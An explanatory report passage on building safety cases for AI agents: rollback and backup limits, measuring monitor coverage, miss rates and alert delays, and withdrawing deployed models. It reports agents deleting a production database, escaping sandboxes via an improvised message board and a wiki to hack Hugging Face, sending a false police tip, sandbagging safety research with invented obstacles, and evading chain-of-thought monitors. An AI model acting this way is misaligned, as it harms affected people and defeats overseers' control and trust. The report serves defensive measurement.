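Waghmare and Sufi also tested several undo procedures. In one set of tests an agent edited a file, and in some runs a colleague edited it afterwards. Restoring a saved snapshot always brought back the original text, but it also erased the colleague's work in all eight runs where the colleague had edited the file. A three-way merge, which compares the saved version with the agent's version and the current one, did better. If the colleague had changed a different paragraph, the merge removed only the agent's edit. If both had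 changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

Undoing an agent's action can also delete other people's later work, and a careless check can miss the loss. In a database test, the agent created a table, somebody else added a row to it, and the undo procedure deleted the table. The database then matched its original state exactly, so comparing the two states would not have revealed the lost row. In Git, a system programmers use to store successive versions of their code, the command for undoing the latest change removed a colleague's later change from the history and left the agent's in place. A rehearsal therefore needs to confirm both that the mistaken effect is gone and that any legitimate work done since is still there.

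Recovery also depended on details that cannot be inferred from a tool's name. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back an unsaved plain-text draft in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three recovered a draft from a rich-text editor. The shop should rehearse recovery on its own software, with the credentials the on-call engineer would have at 03:30.

These experiments show some ways recovery can fail, but not how often it does. Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to test particular claims, used small artificial files, and had people and agents make their changes one after another. They do not claim that their classes reduce harm in real use.

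The shop can measure how often some kinds of recovery fail. A script could restore account records on 300 varied copies overnight, and if every restoration succeeded, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1% for cases like those tested. But the shop may get only a few chances a year to see how well it recovers money from customers, so this kind of recovery should get much less credit.

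### How long recovery stays possible

Suppose the payment processor holds each refund for one hour before sending the money. On the bad night the agent issued 100 false refunds between 01:00 and 03:30. If the engineer starts cancelling at 03:30, she can cancel only the 40 refunds from the last hour, worth $2,400, because the other $3,600 has already been sent. With a three-hour hold she could cancel all 100, but she would have only half an hour before the first ones were sent. "Refunds can be cancelled" is true in both cases, so the safety case has to state the cancellation window and compare it with the time to stop.

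Such a window can be unclear, as PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, found in April 2026. In *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Jacobs describes how a coding agent (Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) hit a credential problem in a test environment. The agent assumed that a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway belonged only to the test environment, and deleted it to try to fix the problem. In nine seconds, a single call deleted the production database and its recent backups, which were on the same volume. The agent could do this because its access token had very broad permissions.

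PocketOS's newest usable copy of its data was three months old. Its founder, Jer Crane, spent hours with customers reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway at first indicated it could not recover the data, but restored it a few days later. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also records the recovery.

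The early reports of a permanent loss were wrong. A copy existed, but only Railway could restore it, so PocketOS could not have promised a recovery in advance. That makes the deletion hard to recover in Waghmare and Sufi's terms, even though the data came back. The rental businesses could not get back the hours they had spent on emergency work.

Railway's answers to other customers show that whether a volume could be recovered depended on how it was deleted. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on its support forum, a customer asked about a volume that had disappeared on 13 April. An employee replied that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. Railway's 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions through its website. Agents normally use the programming interface, so their deletions were usually permanent. In *Any changes to protect database backups from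 volume delete?*, sungkhum asked whether Railway would change this after the PocketOS incident and was told that it had introduced a two-day grace period.

Even that doesn't cover every deletion. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted a set of tables inside a database asked for the same help as PocketOS and was told that the two cases were very different. Railway keeps snapshots in case somebody deletes a whole volume, but a command run inside the database doesn't look to Railway like a volume deletion.

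SecurityLab's *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (2026) reports a second incident, in which an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and backups saved only part of the data.

For each kind of data, the shop should know how old the newest copy might be, how long copies last and who can restore them. Railway's *Backups* documentation describes daily, weekly or monthly schedules, with each copy kept for a limited time. With daily backups, a deletion can permanently erase up to a day of work. Slow corruption is worse, because the last clean copy may expire before anyone notices. The shop should also keep at least one copy where the agent's credentials can't reach it.

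### Compensation and automatic undo

When nobody can restore the earlier state, the shop has to use compensation instead. Software engineers often organise this as a saga, which *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes as a long task split into smaller ones, each paired with an action that offsets it. Suppose the shop's agent reserves a replacement item and books a courier, but then fails to charge the customer. The software cancels the courier and then releases the item. The shop still pays the cancellation fee, so the saga limits the loss but doesn't eliminate it.

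*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this pattern to groups of language-model agents and stores the inputs, outputs and context of every step for later compensation. *Robust Agent Compensation* objects that SagaLLM still relies on a language model to work out the inputs for the compensating call, and the model may get them wrong. This matters when the original fault was in the model. The shop would do better to take the refund number straight from a log.

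Some systems use an undo agent to reverse actions. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, STRATUS, as keeping a stack of executed actions and using a severity score to decide whether to keep or reverse each batch. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a related system, TaskVM, which operates ordinary applications through the screen. TaskVM plans each recovery from a record of completed actions and tells the user which effects it cannot undo. It restored the earlier state in 4 of 6 trials. Two comparison agents failed in all 8 of their combined trials, but the comparison is uneven because they had no restore command. TaskVM's result is also compatible with a true success rate from about 22% to 96%.

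Before an agent makes a change, Kang and colleagues' own system, POLAR, checks whether the change can be undone. A person lists in advance which tools undo which others and how completely. POLAR searches this list for a sequence of steps that would reverse the change, and scores the sequence by its weakest step, so a single irreversible step brings the score to zero. POLAR blocks any action that scores below 0.8.

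Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. It raised the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. On airline bookings, it helped four of the weaker models, but the best model's score fell from 0.66 to 0.54, probably because POLAR also blocked correct actions. Task scores do not measure prevented harm, as Kang and colleagues point out, so POLAR might still be worth using where mistakes do serious damage. They also warn that an inverse sequence is only a hypothesis about recovery, though it is a good way to decide what to rehearse.

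Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, define a cruder measure, the *reversibility ratio*, which is the share of a task's available tools that are either read-only or exactly reversible. They argue that better planning can't remove the consequences of an action the agent has already taken and can't reverse, which is true almost by definition.

Zhai and colleagues also propose that when a user changes the instructions halfway through a task, the agent should go back to just before the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and keep everything before it. In an experiment of 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this matched the quality of starting again, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps. The result shows that selective rollback can save work, but the experiment did not measure how often recovery succeeds on live systems. The ratio of reversible tools to all tools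 is a flawed safety measure because it ignores how often the agent uses each tool. An agent with nine reversible tools and one for sending email has a ratio of 0.9, even if half of its actions are sending email.

### When recovery does more damage

An agent that tries to repair its own mistakes can add to them. Suppose the payment service issues a refund but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees an error and tries again, and the customer gets two refunds. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) introduced this fault into 12 workflows with two small open models. The agents completed 84% of tasks without the fault. With it, they recovered correctly in only 47% of the cases they had otherwise managed. Simply retrying produced a duplicate in 53% of trials. The larger commercial models tested showed a similar gap between completing a task and recovering from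 a fault.

One remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a server detect and ignore a repeated request. Keys prevented every duplicate in the three workflows whose servers supported them. Six other workflows had no protection against repeats, so the overall duplicate rate was 45% even with keys. The shop should check whether its payment service supports these keys, because adding them on the agent's side has no effect if the server ignores them.

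Unstaged failures can end the same way. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recorded runs in which an agent's code had failed after making some of its changes. In 30 of 143 cases, the agent's recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. They estimate a rate of about 25% after weighting for how they drew the sample. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something. The others deleted user data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. A rule that searched for repeated calls found only 41% of the harm, so an alarm for double refunds would not be enough.

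Operators sometimes need to undo a change to the agent itself. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) compared two ways of reverting changes to an agent's instructions. Restoring a saved copy brought back the agent's earlier behaviour. Asking a model to reverse the change without showing it the old instructions did not, although the test covered only three similar attempts. Neither method reverses actions the agent has already taken, so a shop that rolls back a bad update must still deal with any refunds the agent issued under it.

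There is little research on this kind of recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next, and only 27 offered any form of rollback. Those 27 include systems that restore only the agent's own memory or a half-finished task. Fewer still can reverse effects on the outside world, such as a payment. The survey found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded after something had gone wrong, or what resources it took. Developers therefore have no published success rate to rely on, though the survey doesn't claim to cover the whole field.

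Agents also depend on outside systems that were not built for them. *Agent libOS* (2026) notes that existing guarantees about external effects hold only within the scope of specific mechanisms, such as a record of completed requests. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside systems tag everything an agent does in one task, so that they can revert it all together. They would also either treat each change as provisional until somebody confirms it or provide a way to compensate for it. Few services offer all this today, but the shop could arrange a simple version now by holding refunds for three hours.

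### Measuring the recoverable share by value

Once the shop has classified and rehearsed its agent's actions, it can estimate how much of a loss it would recover. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions that change something, and the shop estimates what each would cost if it were wrong and nobody reversed it.

| Class | Actions | Loss per action | Total loss | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
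| Restorable | 900 | $50 | $45,000 | 28% |
| Compensable | 80 | $200 | $16,000 | 10% |
| Irreversible | 20 | $5,000 | $100,000 | 62% |
| All | 1,000 | | $161,000 | 100% |

Of the 1,000 actions, 90% are restorable, but they account for only 28% of the possible loss, because 20 irreversible actions account for more of it than the other 980 combined. A safety case that reported only the 90% figure would be accurate but would badly mislead readers about the possible loss.

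The 28% figure also depends on every restoration working. If rehearsals support a success rate of only 90%, the restorable part falls from $45,000 to $40,500. If compensating for a $200 mistake costs $60, the shop saves $140 each time, or $11,200 over 80 actions. The recoverable total is then $51,700, or 32% of the possible loss.

Better backups could raise that figure by a few points at most. The shop would gain far more by requiring a person to approve the 20 irreversible actions. The agent acting alone could then lose $61,000, of which $45,000, or 74%, is restorable before allowing for failed recoveries. The approver can still make mistakes, so the safety case must still include the $100,000, with human approval as the safeguard against losing it.

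These percentages apply to an agent that is equally likely to go wrong in any of its actions. That may be a reasonable assumption for random faults, in which case the recoverable share can be used in the formula for expected loss. But an attacker who controlled the agent could go straight to the 20 actions that nobody can undo. For a worst-case bound, the shop should assume that those actions come first and that it recovers nothing from them.

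## Measuring what monitoring catches and how quickly

A three-hour hold on refunds helps the shop only if somebody notices a false refund within three hours. Monitoring that detects an irreversible action, such as a leak, can at most prevent the next one. Either way, the safety case needs figures for how much the monitoring catches and how soon a person reacts.

An operator has to measure four quantities separately: coverage, the miss rate, false alarms and the time until a person looks at an alert. *Coverage* is the share of the agent's activity that the monitoring watches, and false alarms are alerts about harmless activity. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Google DeepMind proposed measuring coverage, detection and response time for its own agents. That list omits false alarms, which matter because they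 limit how many real alerts people have time to read.

| Quantity | How to measure it | How far to trust the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Compare the monitor's log with an independent record of the agent's activity, such as network or billing records | Well, if the independent record is complete |
| Miss rate | Stage harmful episodes, and review a random sample of activity that raised no alert | Poorly, because nobody knows how many real episodes there were |
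| False alarms | Count the alerts that turn out to be harmless | Well, if somebody investigates every alert |
| Time until a person looks | Subtract the time of the first harmful action from the time a reviewer opened the alert | Well for incidents that people have found, not at all for the rest |

A good monitor can still miss most harmful episodes if many of them occur in activity it doesn't cover. If a monitor covers 90% of activity and flags 95% of the harmful episodes there, it catches 85.5% of all harmful episodes, provided that harm is spread evenly. If half of the harmful episodes occur in the uncovered tenth, it catches only 47.5%. Something similar happened at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Diario TI, Anthropic reviewed only a 0.2% sample of one part of its internal traffic, and the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations occurred in that part of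 the traffic. If sessions are sampled at random, a harmful session has a 1 in 500 chance of review, and an incident spread over 100 sessions has only an 18% chance of appearing in the sample.

False alarms are easy to count, and they can overwhelm reviewers. Suppose an agent runs 1 million sessions, of which 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 90 of those along with 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers then face about 10,000 false alarms and have to open about 112 alerts for each harmful session they find. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them all takes about 840 hours. The operator could reduce false alarms by raising the alert threshold, but the monitor would then usually miss more harmful sessions.

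An alert can also be hard to classify. A Google DeepMind prototype reviewed about a million tasks by coding agents, and most of the events it flagged came from misunderstandings or overeager agents. Somebody looking for a hostile AI may consider these false alarms, but a misunderstanding can still do damage, as it did when an agent deleted PocketOS's database. The operator should therefore decide which events are harmful before counting true and false alarms.

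The fourth quantity depends on when measurement starts. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that an earlier OpenAI system reviewed sessions of the company's internal coding agents within 30 minutes after they ended. If an agent misbehaves one hour into a ten-hour session, a review 30 minutes after the session ends comes nine and a half hours after the misbehavior.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. Agents that got stuck began to share discoveries on a message board they had improvised inside an internal service for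 installing software. They found a way onto the internet and searched other companies' systems for answers.

OpenAI already had monitors for this kind of misbehaviour. They read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents. But OpenAI says they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", so they could not have caught the misbehaviour there, however good they were.

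OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards in these evaluations to measure the models' full capabilities. That is a good reason to remove a filter that blocks an agent's actions, but a weak reason to leave out a monitor that only alerts staff, because an alert doesn't lower the agent's score.

Other kinds of monitoring did pick up signs of trouble. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission around 26 May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about an agent scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Another alert followed on 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the software service. Staff took the service offline, found that somebody had gained administrator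 access to it, and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and extended their access until 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected its data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 19 July, an alert about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI to investigate its own systems, and it connected the attack to its agents a day later.

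Detection took 8 days counting from the break-in, 11 days counting from 8 July, when the agents regained internet access, and 54 days counting from 26 May. One could even argue that it was almost immediate, since The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* stresses that an internal team noticed the escape in May. The useful figure for a loss bound is the time until somebody understood enough to act. The people who looked in June had found the message board, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response in early July did not see its significance. A drill should therefore record both when somebody first opened the alert and when the right person understood it.

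### The system OpenAI built afterwards

OpenAI extended its monitoring and published a description on 29 October, in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The system has four layers and reserves the most expensive checks for the most suspicious activity. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) explains them as follows:

1. Activation probes, which are small classifiers, look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI has tuned them to catch as much as possible, at the price of false alarms.
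2. An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, its chain of thought and its use of tools.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs the case. It can read the agent's entire history and run code in a sandbox.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag. OpenAI can use any misbehaviour the reviewer finds in that sample to estimate how much the probes are missing in the other 95%.

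The random 5% sampling is not used for all traffic. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026), the training runs of the most advanced models and all internal traffic from OpenAI's coding agent Codex skip the probes and go directly to the AI reviewer. This check is stricter because the reviewer reads all of it. But sampling what the probes passed can't measure what the reviewer misses. That would require someone to re-examine traffic the reviewer had cleared. OpenAI lists audits of internal traffic among its tests of the system but, as Diario TI notes, publishes no detection rates.

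For the workloads that skip the probes, the reviewer checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. The most urgent alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes.

Some alerts wait longer than 15 minutes before a person reads them. Because of false alarms, only alerts from frontier training, the training of the most advanced models, can wake somebody at any hour. OpenAI has turned alerts off for internal Codex traffic, and alerts from other work wait for office hours. If office hours start at 09:00, one raised at 18:00 on a Friday waits 63 hours. Since the false alarm rate affects how long alerts wait, an operator who reports the two separately should check that they come from the same settings.

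The coverage figures also need checking. Blockchain News reported that OpenAI's earlier system covered over 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, tested the version in use until 21 July and found gaps in it. One was that about 10% of the Codex traffic it should have monitored may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the problems.

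A business that uses a model can't rely on the developer to monitor it. OpenAI runs a version of the system on outside customers' use of tools, but only for models above its critical threshold for cybersecurity and through some of its programming interfaces. This version can pause a conversation or alert a business customer, but it does not routinely pass cases to people at OpenAI. OpenAI's monitoring also wouldn't show whether a customer of the hypothetical shop had really returned the goods. The shop needs its own check, such as matching refunds against the warehouse's record of returns.

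### What a replay can show

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded activity of the July agents with its current monitors running. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the recorded breach of Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI had taken 11 days to detect the activity.

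The replay is evidence that the monitors can detect this behaviour when it appears in the data they receive, and it shows how quickly the software reacts. A monitoring system that failed the replay would be hard to justify. But the result depends on several conditions that did not hold in July or may not hold next time.

The first is that the monitors are switched on. The replay assumes full coverage, which OpenAI lacked. Measuring actual coverage requires a separate count of which workloads are now monitored.

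When OpenAI reviewed old transcripts after the incident, it also used "the hindsight of our investigation" to improve its monitor's ability to find the behaviours involved. If the monitors in the replay included those improvements, OpenAI tested them on the same case it had tuned them to catch. It could have learned more by also replaying the incident to the version of the monitor that existed on 7 July.

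These figures also depend on which event counts as the escape. In OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the internet on 8 July, about three days before they broke into Hugging Face, and an agent got out by another route late on 9 July. A margin of a little over 30 hours fits the later escape better. If the margin was measured from that escape, the 30-minute figure may not describe how the monitors would have handled the earlier one.

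The replay also ends with an alert, which people still have to respond to. In June, staff investigated an alert about related activity and let the run continue. The agents escaped on the night of Thursday 9 July. If alerts from evaluations wait for office hours, as Diario TI's account suggests, somebody would have seen this one on Friday morning, about a day before the break-in. If the agents had escaped one night later, the alert could have waited until Monday 13 July, when they had already been inside Hugging Face's systems for two days.

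Recorded agents can't react to an intervention either. If staff had stopped one agent on 10 July, others might have read about it on the message board and changed their plans. A replay of an incident also contains little ordinary work, so it can't measure false alarms. A monitor that raised an alert about everything would get a perfect score. OpenAI could test for false alarms by running the same monitors, with the same settings, on a normal week of traffic and publishing the number of alerts.

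Finally, however many agents took part, they shared a message board and copied each other's methods, so the replay counts as only one trial.

Outsiders have not confirmed the result. Diario TI found no published validation, and METR's investigation (2026) concentrated on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July and excluded OpenAI's planned fixes. That may change, because OpenAI announced in November that staff from four outside organisations would work with it as embedded assessors (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that their access was very narrow and that only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI says it expects to deepen these relationships. To check the replay properly, an assessor would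 need the original logs, the history of changes to the monitors and the alerts from ordinary traffic.

A live incident in September is better evidence in some ways, because the monitors had to catch something that was still happening and people had to respond in real time. During a training run, a model used DNS, the internet's address system, to get online from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused this kind of training for its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment. But the incident happened in frontier training, the only kind of work whose alerts can wake staff at any hour. OpenAI therefore began its review within 18 minutes under its best conditions, and the next incident may not happen under the same ones.

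### Incidents that took weeks to find

Other incidents in 2026 took much longer to detect. On 18 July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Diario TI. Diario TI also reports that METR criticised Anthropic for human reviews that ran days late.

OpenAI's agents also turned DSEWiki, a German-language programming wiki, into a message board. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that this began in May, in an environment where OpenAI had intended agents to be able to read from the internet but not write to it. Outside researchers made it public in September. The wiki's administrator had noticed the pages and started deleting them, but the agents kept posting. Because the people an agent affects may notice its behavior first, an operator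 should give outsiders an easy way to report it.

A safety case can't rely on an average of these delays, because any list of known delays leaves out the incidents that nobody has found yet, and those have the longest delays. Statisticians call this problem censoring, and it makes detection look faster than it is. The delays were 18 minutes for the September escape, 11 days for the Hugging Face incident and 72 days for the false police tip, which gives a mean of 28 days. Without the police tip, which Anthropic knew nothing about until 28 September, the mean would have been five and a half days.

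A scheduled check can provide a limit on detection time that doesn't rely on past delays. If the shop compares every refund with the warehouse's records on the first of each month, it should find any false refund that the alarm misses within 31 days, provided the records are right. The shop can then use the measured alert time for episodes that the alarm catches and 31 days for those it misses. For a leak of customer data, the shop may have no records to check against, so it may have to assume that it will never find out.

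### When a new model is harder to monitor

A miss rate measured accurately on one model may not apply to another. *Monitorability* is how reliably someone who sees a model's reasoning and actions can detect misbehaviour. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, was less monitorable than its earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's warning that, if monitorability declines in the same way in later models, the company would soon have "significantly reduced confidence in detecting many forms of misaligned behaviors" with its current systems.

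The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's account of a case its monitors missed. Researchers noticed that, on safety research, Astra added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

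OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme for the safety versions and about 16% for the capability versions. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. Marcus Williams, quoted by thezvi, sees no evidence of a strategy and suggests that the model finds the safety tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse openly. People found the problem by checking the quality of the work, so operators should monitor results as well as reasoning.

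Later measurements are consistent with this. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, which describes GPT-6.2 Astra as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The newer model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In thezvi's view, monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, for now.

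A measurement at Anthropic suggests that seeing a model's reasoning can make a monitor worse. In one incident with the model Mythos 5, METR found that a monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the chain of thought and about 50% when it could not. The model's justifications probably persuaded the monitor. This was a single incident, but operators can easily repeat the comparison by running their monitor on their own recorded cases with and without the reasoning.

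Developers could also make a model harder to monitor by penalizing it when its chain of thought reveals misconduct, because the model may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping it. OpenAI says it has seen this effect, so it neither changes the reward for a training sample that a monitor flags nor discards the sample.

### Estimating the miss rate from staged incidents

Suppose an operator stages 60 incidents and the monitoring catches them all. By the rule of three, the miss rate is below about 3/60, or 5%, with 95% confidence. If it had missed one, the limit would be about 8%.

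The 5% limit holds only for incidents of the kinds the operator staged, in the same proportions. Suppose the 60 staged incidents consisted of ten each of six kinds, such as false refunds, leaked order histories and changed passwords. For leaks alone, monitoring would have caught ten out of ten, which is still compatible with a miss rate of 26%. If most real incidents were leaks, the 5% limit would not apply. The 60 staged incidents also provide no limit on the miss rate for kinds of incident the operator did not stage.

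Some real failures are not on the list. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw kinds of failure that tests before deployment had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from these failures and began to monitor entire sequences of actions. An operator can do the same on a smaller scale by adding every real incident and near miss to the set it stages.

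Staged incidents can also be too easy. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Somebody has to make up the chain of thought in a synthetic transcript, and if it openly states a plan to cheat, the monitor will do better than it would against a model like Astra. Some of the 60 incidents should therefore include no suspicious reasoning, so that the monitor has to judge by actions alone. Models may also recognize a staged test and act differently than in ordinary work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this awareness and whether test results hold outside the tests.

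Even an unrealistic set of incidents is useful for comparing monitors. OpenAI found that monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more incidents than those built on GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. OpenAI cautions that this was partly because it had optimised the monitoring instructions for Sol.

Incidents reported independently of the monitor provide a further check on its miss rate. Blockchain News relays a claim that OpenAI's earlier monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported independently. If employees report 20 episodes and the monitor had already flagged 16, its estimated miss rate is 20%. This estimate is accurate only if the monitor is as likely to catch the episodes that employees notice as the ones they don't. Employees tend to notice the obvious ones, so the true miss rate is probably higher.

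### Estimating it from a random sample

Unlike staged incidents, a random sample of real activity can include harms nobody thought of. Suppose an agent has run 1 million sessions that raised no alert, and reviewers read a random 50,000 of them (5%) and find nothing harmful.

Let *h* be the number of harmful sessions among the million. Each has a 95% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all of them do is about 0.95^*h*. This falls to 5% when *h* is about 58. The rule of three gives almost the same answer more simply:

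3/50,000 × 1,000,000 = 60

A clean sample of 50,000 sessions is therefore still compatible with about 60 harmful sessions that the monitoring missed. That assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful session they read. If they recognise only 80%, their 50,000 reviews are worth 40,000 perfect ones:

3/(0.8 × 50,000) × 1,000,000 = 75

The operator can estimate the 80% catch rate by secretly adding known harmful sessions to the sample. If reviewers catch 40 of 50, the estimate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 68%, which would raise the limit from 75 to about 88. When the reviewer is an AI model, as it is for OpenAI's random 5%, the added sessions should include some that the first monitor missed, because the reviewer may miss the same kinds of sessions.

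Turning 60 or 75 into a miss rate requires knowing how many harmful sessions the monitoring caught. With 60 misses, the rate would be 5% if the monitoring caught 1,140 harmful sessions and 60% if it caught 40. An agent that rarely misbehaves can therefore pass a very large audit without anyone learning much about its monitor. The operator does learn that harmful sessions are rare, which may be more useful for estimating the average loss.

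Larger samples lower the limit, but the work soon becomes expensive. The table assumes two minutes per session.

| Sessions reviewed, with no harm found | Missed harmful sessions still possible | If reviewers catch 80% | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | 375 | 333 hours |
| 50,000 | 60 | 75 | 1,667 hours |
| 200,000 | 15 | 19 | 6,667 hours |

The shop could get more from the same hours by sampling unevenly. If only 20,000 of the million sessions involved access to a customer's order history, reviewers could read all of those in 667 hours and spend the remaining 1,000 hours on a random 30,000 of the others. They would find nearly every recognisable leak in those 20,000 sessions. The limit for the remaining sessions would rise only from about 60 to about 98.

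Random sampling is least useful for catching a single disastrous session, which reviewers would read only after the damage was done. A 5% sample has a one in 20 chance of including that session, and reviewers would have to read 950,000 of the million sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

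## Checking that access to a model can be withdrawn in time

An alert does not stop an agent by itself. The shop's agent kept issuing refunds for an hour after the alarm woke the engineer, first while she decided what to do and then because the second copy of the key still worked. A safety case that relies on withdrawing access therefore needs evidence about how people decide, as well as evidence that the switch works.

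### From blocking one user to shutting down

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the ways of withdrawing a deployed model into five groups. It focuses on developers who run their models on servers they control and give customers access over the internet.

| Degree | What the developer does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Blocks certain people or groups, or keeps access only for an approved list | Little, if the developer can tell users apart |
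| Limit frequency | Caps the number of prompts, tool calls, users or applications | Slows everybody down, and the harm continues at a lower rate |
| Restrict capabilities | Filters outputs, shortens the model's working memory, or limits how far it can act alone | Blocks some legitimate work, and may take weeks to build |
| Restrict uses | Bans high-stakes applications, or cuts the model off from tools such as a web browser | Breaks products that rely on those uses |
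| Shut down | Takes the model off the market, cuts the power or deletes the model | Breaks every product that depends on the model, and may send customers to a competitor |

The milder measures are useful mainly because people are more willing to take them. The shop's engineer hesitated because the only measure she had would have left customers without answers until morning. If she could have revoked the agent's permission to issue refunds and left it answering questions, she would have had little reason to wait. Even a limit of ten refunds an hour from 02:30 would have saved $1,800 of the $2,400 the shop lost after the alarm. But somebody has to build these options beforehand.

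A model gets harder to shut down the longer it has been in use. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days, before many products depended on either. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once customers have built it into their own services.

### Who may decide, and on what evidence

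In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical incidents, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at 01:00 to get more computing power. An automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential customers. By 05:00 the security team has worked out that somebody or something has tampered with the requests. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team's leader checks that the written plan allows a shutdown without their approval, then shuts the model down. If the plan hadn't allowed this, the model would have kept serving the essential customers until the team reached someone who could approve the shutdown.

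A reviewer can check this at a company by picking a random hour, such as 04:00 on a Sunday, and asking who could order a shutdown then and who would stand in for that person. The reviewer can also ask whether the person on duty expects to get into trouble for raising a false alarm. O'Brien and colleagues suggest copying Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on a production line stop it. Amazon's customer service staff can similarly pull a product from sale after reports of defects.

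The person who decides also needs to know how sure to be, and simple arithmetic can help. A real fault costs the shop $2,400 an hour. Suppose that shutting off the agent costs $300 an hour in lost sales. Stopping is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of a real fault is above 300/2,400, or 12.5%. If the engineer thought a fault and a product recall were equally likely, her 40 minutes of investigation had an expected cost of $800. Stopping the agent for those 40 minutes would have cost $200. She should have stopped it first and investigated afterwards. (The sum can come out the other way, for example in a hospital where an outage would endanger patients.)

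OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind after the Hugging Face break-in. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, staff had investigated a genuine alert and let the run continue, which under the new rule would have required proof that it was harmless.

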